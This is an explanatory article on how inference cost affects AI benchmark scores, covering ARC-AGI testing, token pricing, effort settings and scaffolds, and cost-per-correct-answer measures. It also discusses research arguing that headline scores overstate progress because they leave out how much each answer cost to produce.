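# AI Benchmark Scores and the Computational Cost of Each Answer

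## How computation enters a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be competition mathematics, doctoral-level science questions, bugs in real software or visual puzzles, and the result is usually a single percentage. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and many people outside the industry read them as a record of how fast AI is improving. Until about 2024, the computation needed to produce a score got little attention. Then developers began to release models that score higher the longer they compute, so one model could have several scores on the same test, each requiring a different amount of computation.

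### How testers produce a score

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised in 2019, are a good example because their testing procedure is public. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, tests new models on the puzzles. For each model, it writes a configuration file that sets the model's name, how much reasoning it does and how much text it may produce. The model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, and it cannot search the web or run code. It gets two tries, a convention that *BDH-CQ* (2026), a paper on a very small puzzle-solving network, also follows. ARC Prize runs the set only once per model, and its policy caps spending at $10,000 a run. The foundation's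 contest for open-source entries has had a much lower limit, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* at one time gave as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

Most of these choices can change the score even when the questions stay the same. The user usually chooses the amount of reasoning through an effort setting, with levels such as "low", "high" and "max", which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The scaffold (ARC Prize and many others say "harness") is the software around the model that supplies the instructions, any tools, the memory and the retries. Scaffolds matter most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a code editor or a search engine.

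In July 2026, results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a scaffold can affect a score. This newest version of the benchmark replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under ARC Prize's deliberately plain scaffold. That scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game afresh. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had old material summarised, the model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that it is fair to use general settings open to every customer, but not scaffolds built for the benchmark.

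### The bill for one answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. They publish one price for the tokens that go in and a higher one for the tokens that come out. The cost of an answer is then

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the news item *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra Frontier AI Model*. At those prices, a 500-token question costs half a cent and a 200-token reply costs one cent, for a total of 1.5 cents. If the model writes 40,000 tokens of working before giving the same reply, the output costs $2.01 and the whole answer is about 134 times as expensive, with no gain in accuracy if the short answer was already right.

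Models that work in the second way are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The user often sees little of this working but pays for it as output. Cottier (2025) wrote in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that on many tasks, accuracy improves as one spends more on running the model.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A developer pays to train a model once, before release, while inference costs money every time the model answers. Benchmark bills cover only inference. ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions, for example, limit running costs to $10,000 but set no limit on spending to train the underlying model. A developer can therefore improve a score through better or longer training without adding to the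 benchmark bill, although it will presumably try to recover the money through its prices.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more computation is to use a larger model. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the cheapest. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran all three at maximum effort on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Sol scored 59 points at $1.04 a task, Terra scored 55 at about half Sol's cost, and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth of Sol's cost.

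Longer reasoning is the second way to raise a score with more computation, and its returns tend to shrink. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles at four effort settings: 88.0% for $0.67 a puzzle, 91.5% for $0.91, 92.0% for $1.04 and 92.5% for $2.33. The last half point more than doubled the cost per puzzle. The later Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, going from high to maximum effort still added about two points.

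A scaffold can also make a model take more steps, for example by having it check and revise its work. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at the end of 2025 the best commercial model by itself scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle, while a scaffold that put Google's Gemini 3 Pro through rounds of refinement reached 54% at $30 a puzzle. The two results used different models, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference. Input costs also grow in long tasks, because an agent typically rereads the record of its own work at each step.

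Finally, a system can attempt the same question many times and pick one of the answers, by a vote or by some test of which is best. This suits ARC-AGI because a candidate program can be tested on the example grids. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) covers several such systems. An early one by Greenblatt sampled programs in bulk, at roughly $400 a puzzle. Berman's 2024 system evolved Python programs over successive generations and reached 53.6% at about $29 a puzzle. A 2025 version that evolved written instructions and used a stronger model reached 79.6% at $8.42, and Pang's system reached 77.1% for an estimated $2.56 by building up a library of reusable ideas. The cost of repeated attempts therefore depends a good deal on how well the scaffold selects what to try next.

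### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Repeated attempts were also behind the result that brought the cost of scores to wide attention. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize presented scores for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. Earlier models had done badly on ARC-AGI: GPT-4o, from the same year, managed 5%. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 in two settings on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the public internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now gives these figures:

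| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Tokens in total | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The totals are the number of tokens multiplied by a single price of $80 per million. Dividing the tokens by the number of puzzles and the number of samples per puzzle gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so almost all the extra money went on more samples rather than longer ones. The extra spending raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, at about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

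Money alone does not explain o3's result. Most of the improvement from 5% had already come in the low setting, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 there. Still, $26 was about five times the $5 or so that the foundation had paid people to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize decided that from then on, anyone reporting a score would also have to report its cost.

The high setting is commonly said to cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while the table gives $4,560. The estimates differ because they apply different prices to the same number of tokens. ARC Prize at first withheld the figure because OpenAI had set no price for o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted what it did disclose: the low setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, and the high setting used roughly 172 times the compute. The $6,677 implies a price of about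 $60 per million tokens, which would put the high setting at around $3,400 a puzzle. In spring 2025 ARC Prize decided that the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, was a better guide and raised its estimate to perhaps $30,000, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported. The table's figure dates from December 2025 and uses the price of a later model, o3-pro.

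Customers could not buy the system that scored 87.5%. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to The Decoder.

Comparable scores quickly became cheap, though. By November 2025 a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had matched the 87.5%, at a presumed cost of $44 a puzzle according to a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). By the summer of 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 at its low setting had passed that score for 67 cents a puzzle, nearly 7,000 times less than the current estimate for o3. The price in late 2026 is probably lower still. ARC Prize's *Results* show the leading models at 98.5% in November 2026, and even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, at 89.0%. Some of the fall in price may be specific to these puzzles, because developers have had years to train on the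 public ones, and ARC Prize accepts that hidden ones may leak a little each time it sends them to a company's servers.

ARC Prize now calculates costs from the retail price per token, plots every score against them, and labels the scaffold used. A line joins one model's results at different effort settings. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically flatten as thinking time grows. The September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra, published in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, show why a single score is no longer enough. Under the plain scaffold, the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off. With OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. More reasoning and better memory raised the score and lowered the cost, presumably because a model makes fewer wasted moves once it has worked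 out a game. All of the runs cost well over the $10,000 in ARC Prize's written policy.

### What a buyer can use

Practical capability here means what a user can get done with an AI system at a price worth paying, counting failed attempts and the checking of results. Neither the score nor the cost of a single try is enough to determine it. The o3 of December 2024 could solve 87.5% of the puzzles, but at thousands of dollars each, it had next to no practical capability. Claude Opus 4.8 could solve about as many for less than a dollar each. It added only half a point to the score, but it was the larger advance for a user who wanted such puzzles solved. So when a benchmark score rises, a user with a fixed budget needs to know how much of the improvement they can afford.

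One view is that scores exaggerate progress, because much of the improvement has come from more expensive models and longer reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) argues this from historical prices. A second view is that the expense won't matter much for long, because the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that it falls by a factor of about 13 each year. A third view is that benchmarks understate what AI can do, because testers stop too early or spend too little. For example, the testers in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) saved money by ending a model's attempt at a level after five times the typical human number of moves, though they expected the effect on scores to be negligible.

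## Ways to include cost when comparing AI systems

The ranking of two AI systems can reverse depending on how a tester combines their scores with their costs. Suppose system A solves 60% of the tasks in a benchmark at $0.50 per attempt, and system B solves 75% at $3.00. Running 100 tasks once costs $50 with A and $300 with B. B has the better score, but whether it is the better buy depends on what the buyer needs, and four common measures each suit a different need.

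### Four measures of the same two systems

Cost per correct answer is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate:

A: $0.50 ÷ 0.60 = $0.83

B: $3.00 ÷ 0.75 = $4.00

This is the right measure for someone who has many similar tasks, wants to solve as many as possible for the money, and does not mind which ones get solved. For $300, that person would get about 360 right answers from A and 75 from B.

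For someone with exactly 100 tasks, however, A will leave 40 unsolved. Switching to B raises the bill from $50 to $300 and solves 15 more tasks, so each extra solved task costs $250 ÷ 15 = $16.67. That is about four times B's average of $4.00, which is lower because it spreads the $300 over all 75 solved tasks, even though A could have solved 60 for $50.

Price at a fixed score is the lowest cost at which any available system reaches a chosen score. If only A and B are available, a score of 60% costs $0.50 a task, a score of 70% costs $3.00, and 80% is out of reach at any price. This measure is useful for tracking prices over time, as in Roodman's estimate of a thirteenfold fall each year. The result depends heavily on the chosen score, though. A new system that scored 74% at $0.60 a task would lower the price of a 70% score to $0.60 but leave the price of a 75% score at $3.00.

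A budget-capped score is the best score achievable within a set budget. For example, a cap of $1 a task gives 60%, and a cap of $3 gives 75%. This measure suits users with a fixed budget, and some benchmarks build a cap into the test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes two. ResearchGym, which asks agents to do machine-learning research, allows $10 of model use and at most 24 hours on one graphics processor for each task. RE-Bench gives AI agents and human experts the same eight hours on the same hardware.

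Finally, the cost-performance frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on score without costing more. A and B are both on it. A system that scored 70% at $4.00 would not be, because B scores higher and costs less. A buyer can use the frontier to rule out bad purchases, but not to choose between A and B. The difference in cost between systems on the frontier can be large. In the summer of 2026, Willison described a chart of this kind from Artificial Analysis, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 50 points for about 3 cents a task, while the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3.

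A buyer can also mix systems. Sending half the tasks to A and half to B at random would solve 67.5% of them at an average of $1.75 a task. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) notes that random mixing can reach any point on the line between two models on a plot of score against cost. A system that scored 65% at $2.00 a task would be a poor buy because a mixture of A and B would solve 69% for the same price, even though neither A nor B alone beats that system on both score and cost.

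### What a second try is worth

A is cheap enough to run again when it fails. Suppose that a free checker can identify correct answers and that the tries are independent. A then fails twice on 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of the tasks and solves the other 84%. It needs the second try only 40% of the time, so the expected cost per task is $0.50 + 0.40 × $0.50 = $0.70. On these assumptions, A outscores B by nine points for less than a quarter of the price, and B is no longer on the frontier. A's cost per correct answer stays at $0.83 because the retries raise the cost and the number of solutions in the same proportion.

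Some work has free checkers, such as ARC-AGI puzzles with their example grids, or programming with an existing test suite. In much other work, the user of A ends up with two different answers and no cheap way to tell which is right. Paying a person to check them reduces A's advantage, since A produces more wrong answers to check. If a check costs more than $9.50, B is cheaper per correct answer.

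Failures are also independent less often than the calculation assumes. A 60% success rate could mean that A has a 60% chance on every task, or that A can never solve a quarter of the tasks and solves each of the others 80% of the time. In the second case, two tries still cost $0.70 but raise the success rate to only 72%, and more tries can't raise it above 75%.

Real results look more like this second case. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, success can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row, according to Hugging Face. If every try had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be 0.6 to the eighth power, or less than 2%. So the agent must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and much less often on others.

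Switching to another model for the second try has limited benefit because different models tend to fail on the same questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, or 3.5%. The weakest model missed about 35% of the questions. Even if every model had an error rate that high, there would almost certainly be no question that all twelve missed if their errors were independent. However, some of the 107 may have mistakes in the answer key, which could make every model appear wrong.

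### Cost-of-pass, with a human expert in reserve

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, built cost per correct answer into a fuller framework. For a model m and a problem p, they define

cost-of-pass(m, p) = C(m, p) ÷ R(m, p),

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. The formula assumes independent tries, so that a user needs 1/R of them on average to get a right answer. If the model can never solve the problem, R is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite.

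They then take the lowest cost-of-pass of any available model on the problem, or the cost of hiring a human expert if that is lower. They assume the expert is always right and estimate the fee from typical pay and working times. A problem from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, takes an expert about 12 minutes and costs up to $20. A doctoral-level science question from the GPQA Diamond benchmark takes about 35 minutes and costs $58.

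Costs are calculated for each problem before averaging, so the expert acts as a fallback for problems the models can't solve. This can reverse a ranking. On the AIME problems, GPT-4o mini got 14.6% right at about 0.06 cents an attempt, and o1, an early reasoning model, got 72.5% right at 52 cents. Dividing average cost by average accuracy gives 0.4 cents per correct answer for GPT-4o mini and 72 cents for o1. When the expert is included, the average problem costs $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.85 with o1, because GPT-4o mini leaves nearly three-quarters of the problems to the $20 expert. When Erol and colleagues used Indian pay rates instead, cheap models became slightly more attractive because fixing their failures cost less.

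The experiments covered ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025. Each model answered up to 128 questions from each of six benchmarks, eight times per question. Small, cheap models were the best value for simple arithmetic, and reasoning models were the best value for competition mathematics. Over those months, the lowest available cost of solving a problem, with the expert included, halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about every 7.1 months on the AIME. The rankings are now out of date because much better models have replaced all ten.

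Erol and colleagues' findings about techniques for spending more on each answer are less dated. They tested two such techniques, and one for spending less, on the models that were not reasoning models. Majority voting, with three or four answers to each question, saved nothing on any of the six benchmarks. Self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, saved nothing on four of them, though it cut the cost by 25% on GPQA Diamond. The best results came from the method for spending less, TALE-EP, in which the model estimates how many tokens it will need and then tries to keep to the estimate. This cut the cost by two-thirds on primary-school mathematics and by half on GPQA Diamond, but by almost nothing on MATH-500.

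The zero for voting follows from arithmetic and would hold for any model. Three votes triple the cost but can at most triple the chance of a right answer, and they come close to that only when the chance was tiny. Three votes from system A would cost $1.50, so even a perfect score would mean $1.50 per correct answer, against $0.83 for a single try. Voting is therefore a bad way to produce many right answers, but it may still be worth paying for when one particular answer has to be right. Erol and colleagues add that votes can run in parallel, so voting also looks better to a user who is short of time rather than money.

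### How cost changes current rankings

Reporting cost alongside accuracy shows that some systems are both more expensive and less accurate than others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. In most cases, a higher effort setting lowered accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, the public leaderboard shows that Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called Browser-Use completed 40% for $1,577, or $13.14 per completed task, while GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct completed 42% for $171, or $1.36 per completed task. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

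Those agents used models from 2025, but results from September 2026 show the same thing. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. In each case, the model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis. It succeeds only if the diagnosis is right and it has also asked every essential question and taken every required action. The best models get 90.7% of the diagnoses right but succeed on fewer than 30% of the cases. The last column here divides the cost by the success rate:

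| Model | Success rate | Cost per case | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | $0.30 | $1.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | $0.20 | $0.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | $1.09 | $4.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | $0.09 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5% | $0.02 | $0.27 |

GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the five models off the frontier, because both Claude models succeed more often for less than a third of its price. Among the other four, each additional success costs about 61 cents when moving from Luna to Gemini 3.8 Flash, about $1.11 from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Opus 5.5, and nearly $17 from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. The two Opus models differ by only two cases out of 333, with one run per case, so Opus 5 may not be better. These costs cover only the model under test, not the models that played the patient and marked the conversation.

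KlinikeBench also shows how much a budget-capped score can depend on the cap. Fang and colleagues reran 50 of the cases with different step limits. With the usual limit of 32 steps, Opus 5 succeeded on 34% and Grok 4.7 on 22%. With 45 steps, Opus 5 reached 36% and Grok 4.7 reached 50%. Grok 4.7 then fell to 38% with 60 steps and 30% with no limit, which suggests that a fair part of its gain at 45 steps was luck. Still, a tester who used only one of these limits could have ranked either model first, depending on the limit.

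For exam questions, prices differ far more than scores. In a medical study published in November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded what each model cost to use. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $3.29 per thousand correct answers, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.32 and was only one point less accurate. Only four of the twelve models were on the frontier. A majority vote of all twelve cost about ten times as much as the best single model and scored 0.3 points lower. Even the best committee of four, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, gained only 1.1 points for about three times the price.

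Artificial Analysis now publishes a cost per task beside each score on its Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the figure in June, it divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks, including those the model got wrong. It now describes the figure as a weighted average, on pages such as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. Both versions give a cost per attempt. According to the methodology, the index score combines success rates with other quantities, including ratings from head-to-head comparisons of two models' work, so dividing the cost per task by the score doesn't give a cost per correct answer.

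In November 2026, cost per task separated three coding agents with nearly equal scores. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 59 on its separate Coding Agent Index at $6.86 a task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $12.61 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. A one-point lead means little, given how much models vary from day to day. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran the same small set of tests daily in late August 2026 and found that the top three models often swapped places. The difference in cost is much too large to dismiss as daily variation, but it reflects both the model and its scaffold, because Neon ran in Google's coding tool and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's.

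Neon's cost on the Intelligence Index also depends on what Google chose to charge. Neon cost $6.44 a task, about 17% less than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had released three weeks earlier. Neon generated about 15% more tokens than Carbon, so the whole saving came from a lower price per token. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) mentions that Google was offering a 50% launch discount on Carbon, which Artificial Analysis left out of its charts. With that discount, a customer would have paid roughly $3.88 a task for Carbon, well below Neon's $6.44.

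### Hard tasks and expensive mistakes

Comparing systems by cost per correct answer assumes that all correct answers are interchangeable and that wrong answers do no harm, and neither assumption is safe. If A can't solve some tasks, its $0.83 per correct answer is irrelevant to anyone who needs those tasks done. B may solve anywhere from 15 to all 40 of the tasks that A fails, and the two scores alone don't show how many.

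With a reliable way to check answers, the buyer can get most of the benefit of both systems by trying A first and sending only its failures to B. The expected cost is $0.50 + 0.40 × $3.00 = $1.70 a task. The combined score is between 75% and 100%, depending on how many of A's failures B can solve. Even at 75%, each extra task solved costs $8.00 rather than $16.67. Nananukul and Kejriwal similarly recommend consulting a second model on medical questions only when the first is uncertain, instead of asking every model every time.

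Assuming that wrong answers are free leads to absurd results in extreme cases. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. Its cost-of-pass on GPQA Diamond was 0.02 cents, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine entry. Hugging Face reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so its cost per correct answer is practically zero. Erol and colleagues suggest requiring several successes in a row or adding a charge for each failure.

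Such a charge is easy to add to the example. Let V be the value of a right answer and E the damage from a wrong one. The expected gain from a task is then

(success rate × V) − (failure rate × E) − cost per attempt.

B is better than A when 0.15 × (V + E) is more than the extra $2.50 it costs. That happens when V + E is more than $16.67, which is also the price of each extra task. For sorting product reviews, where a right answer is worth a few cents and a mistake does little harm, A is the better choice. Where a mistake costs $100, B is better, even though B costs nearly five times as much per correct answer.

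*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* compares models in this way and adds charges for delay and for declining to answer. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models became the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. DatologyAI, a company that selects training data for AI models, reports in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) that its small image-reading model used 35 times less computation per correct answer than a wordier rival and was about one point less accurate. The paper warns that dividing computation by accuracy gives every point the same value, while a user may care much more about the last one.

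An expensive model can look more reasonable when the comparison also counts wrong answers. In the medical study, the cheapest model per correct answer was Llama 3.1 8B, which got about a third of the questions wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far more accurate. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored highest, but it beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by only 1.5 points at seven times the price. In absolute terms, though, moving from DeepSeek V4 Flash to Qwen 3.7 Plus cost only about 11 cents for each additional correct answer. A hospital would gladly pay that if it could be sure the difference was real, but the confidence intervals of the four leading models overlap on every benchmark.

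## The case that rising spending per answer exaggerates progress

Suppose system A set a benchmark record by solving 60% of the tasks at $0.50 each, and a year later system B set a new one by solving 75% at $3.00 each. B's developer would announce a 15-point gain, but a user who can spend at most $1 per task would still get 60% until B's price falls far enough or a cheaper system matches its score.

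Gundlach and colleagues at MIT think that much of the published record of AI progress consists of scores achieved with far more computation. They call such a score "a smaller advance in practical capability than headline scores suggest". In an earlier workshop version, they wrote that ignoring resources had "led to a warped view of progress". They found that prices were falling fast, and they don't claim that progress is an illusion. They object that a score reported without its cost doesn't separate better technology from heavier spending.

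### Reconstructing the bills

Developers rarely publish what a benchmark run cost, so Gundlach and colleagues calculated it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, publishes the number of tokens each model used. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these counts by the token prices that Artificial Analysis had listed at the time, which they recovered from the Internet Archive. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

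The data cover three benchmarks: the science questions of GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in open-source software. GPQA Diamond has the most price records, 138 for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 for 19 models. Each record gives the cheapest provider's price, and a model gets a new record whenever that price changes. The researchers left out price increases because these usually meant that a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model. This exclusion is reasonable, but it can only make prices appear to fall faster.

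Percentages are awkward to fit with a straight line because they stop at 100, and the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore converted each score Y to its logit:

logit(Y) = ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)).

On the logit scale, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. The scale also fits earlier findings that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as computation increases, because the logit turns such a curve into a straight line.

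They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time.

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. The main results include only models that were on the cost-performance frontier at release. The figures below are the factors by which the cost of a given score fell each year.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
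|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is too wide to be of much use. It includes factors below 1, which mean that prices rose, so the data are compatible with no progress on price and also with a thirtyfold fall each year. Even on GPQA Diamond, the rate varied widely, from a fall of about 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores to 1.7-fold in the lowest.

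Cheaper chips and competition that cuts profit margins explain some of the fall in price. To isolate the effect of better AI, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no provider can charge much more than the running cost. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score from these models fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold (interval 1.5 to 6.8) after allowing for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this estimate with older ones for training, in which the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on using only the best open-weight models. With all of them included, the price fell 1.2-fold a year before the hardware adjustment, which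 is too small to distinguish from no change.

### Why the bill for a record can still rise

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how this can happen while prices fall. Suppose the price of inference falls tenfold, but improving the record by one percentage point takes a hundred times as much inference. If the old record cost $1 to run, the new one would have cost $100 at the old price and costs $10 at the new one. Matching the old score now costs 10 cents.

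The two trends together imply a large price gap between the best score and the next best. If the price of a given score falls fivefold in a year while the cost of the record triples, the new record costs 15 times as much as matching last year's record does now. Whether the higher score is worth the extra money depends on the task and the absolute amounts. The median cost of a run among the frontier models on GPQA Diamond was only 8 cents, so a tenfold increase would matter little to someone with a scientific question to answer, but some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

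If record costs keep rising, Gundlach and colleagues expect that testing will become harder for universities and small research groups, and that the best models, which many consumers can afford today, may become limited to a small group of rich users.

Costs in 2026 have been more erratic than a steady exponential. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June. The Decoder reported that it scored 5.7% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and that the full test cost $9,940, against $4,970 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic charged exactly twice as much per token for Fable 5, so the doubled bill must have come from the price and not from longer answers. Outsiders can't tell how much of the higher price reflected extra computation, so it is unclear whether this is an example of the MIT group's complaint.

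In July, Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 at a lower cost, $2.34 a task compared with $3.14, according to Artificial Analysis. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis put the new top scorer, Claude Fable 5.1, at $3.76 a task. It cost more than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. One effort setting lower, Fable 5.1 scored a point less and cost $2.72. Eight days later, GPT-6 Astra tied Fable 5.1's top score at about 40% of the cost, or roughly $1.50 a task, by Artificial Analysis's measurements. The cost of the top score thus rose by about 60% and then fell by about 60% in under seven weeks, so any trend depends heavily on which dates one picks.

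### How much of the improvement goes with higher spending

The most direct test of the view is to see how fast scores rose once cost is held constant. For this, Gundlach and colleagues turned the equation round:

logit(score) = a + b × time + c × log(cost).

They fitted it with and without the cost term. If spending had not contributed to progress, the yearly trend b would be about the same in both fits.

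| Benchmark and sample | Records | Yearly trend | Trend with cost controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond, record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mock AIME, frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Mock AIME, record-setting | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified, frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

About half of the progress among frontier models on GPQA Diamond appears to have gone with higher spending per answer. Accounting for that spending lowers the trend from 1.30 to 0.68 log-odds a year. If a model scores 50%, its successor a year later would score 79% at the higher rate and 66% at the lower one.

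The main reason to treat that "half" with caution is that controlling for cost makes no difference among the seven record-setting models. Their release dates alone account for 97% of the variation in their scores, which leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. These are the models whose scores make the news, so the result counts against the claim that headlines exaggerate progress, but it is very weak evidence. Among the five record-setting models on the mock AIME, the same method gives the implausible result that spending more lowers the score, probably because it is fitted to so few points.

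Gundlach and colleagues report that the record trend is 48% faster than the cost-adjusted trend on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. They calculate these figures by dividing the uncontrolled trend for record-setting models by the controlled trend for frontier models (1.00 by 0.68 on GPQA Diamond), so the figures mix the effect of cost with the difference between the two samples. Within the frontier sample, controlling for cost lowers the trend by 48% on GPQA Diamond (the match with the other 48% is a coincidence), 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on AIME.

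The frontier sample leaves out any model that costs more than an earlier one without scoring higher, so a link between cost and score is partly built into it. The full sample of 138 records doesn't have this defect, and its GPQA Diamond trend still falls by 39%, from 0.96 to 0.59. Gundlach and colleagues also plotted the best GPQA Diamond score available within various fixed budgets. Scores at the lower budgets rose more slowly than the overall best score and had levelled off.

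None of this shows that higher spending caused the higher scores. Developers can charge more for a model because it is better, in which case controlling for price also removes some real improvement. Expensive models may also have had better training. A cleaner test would run each model at several spending levels and compare models at equal cost, year after year.

### Why mathematics and coding look different

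The coefficients suggest that extra spending matters more on AIME and SWE-bench Verified than on GPQA Diamond. A tenfold increase in cost goes with a gain of 0.57 on the logit scale for GPQA Diamond, 0.73 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 for AIME. (The published results are consistent with each other only if costs are in base-10 logarithms.) From a starting score of 50%, these gains correspond to scores of 64% on GPQA Diamond, 67% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on AIME.

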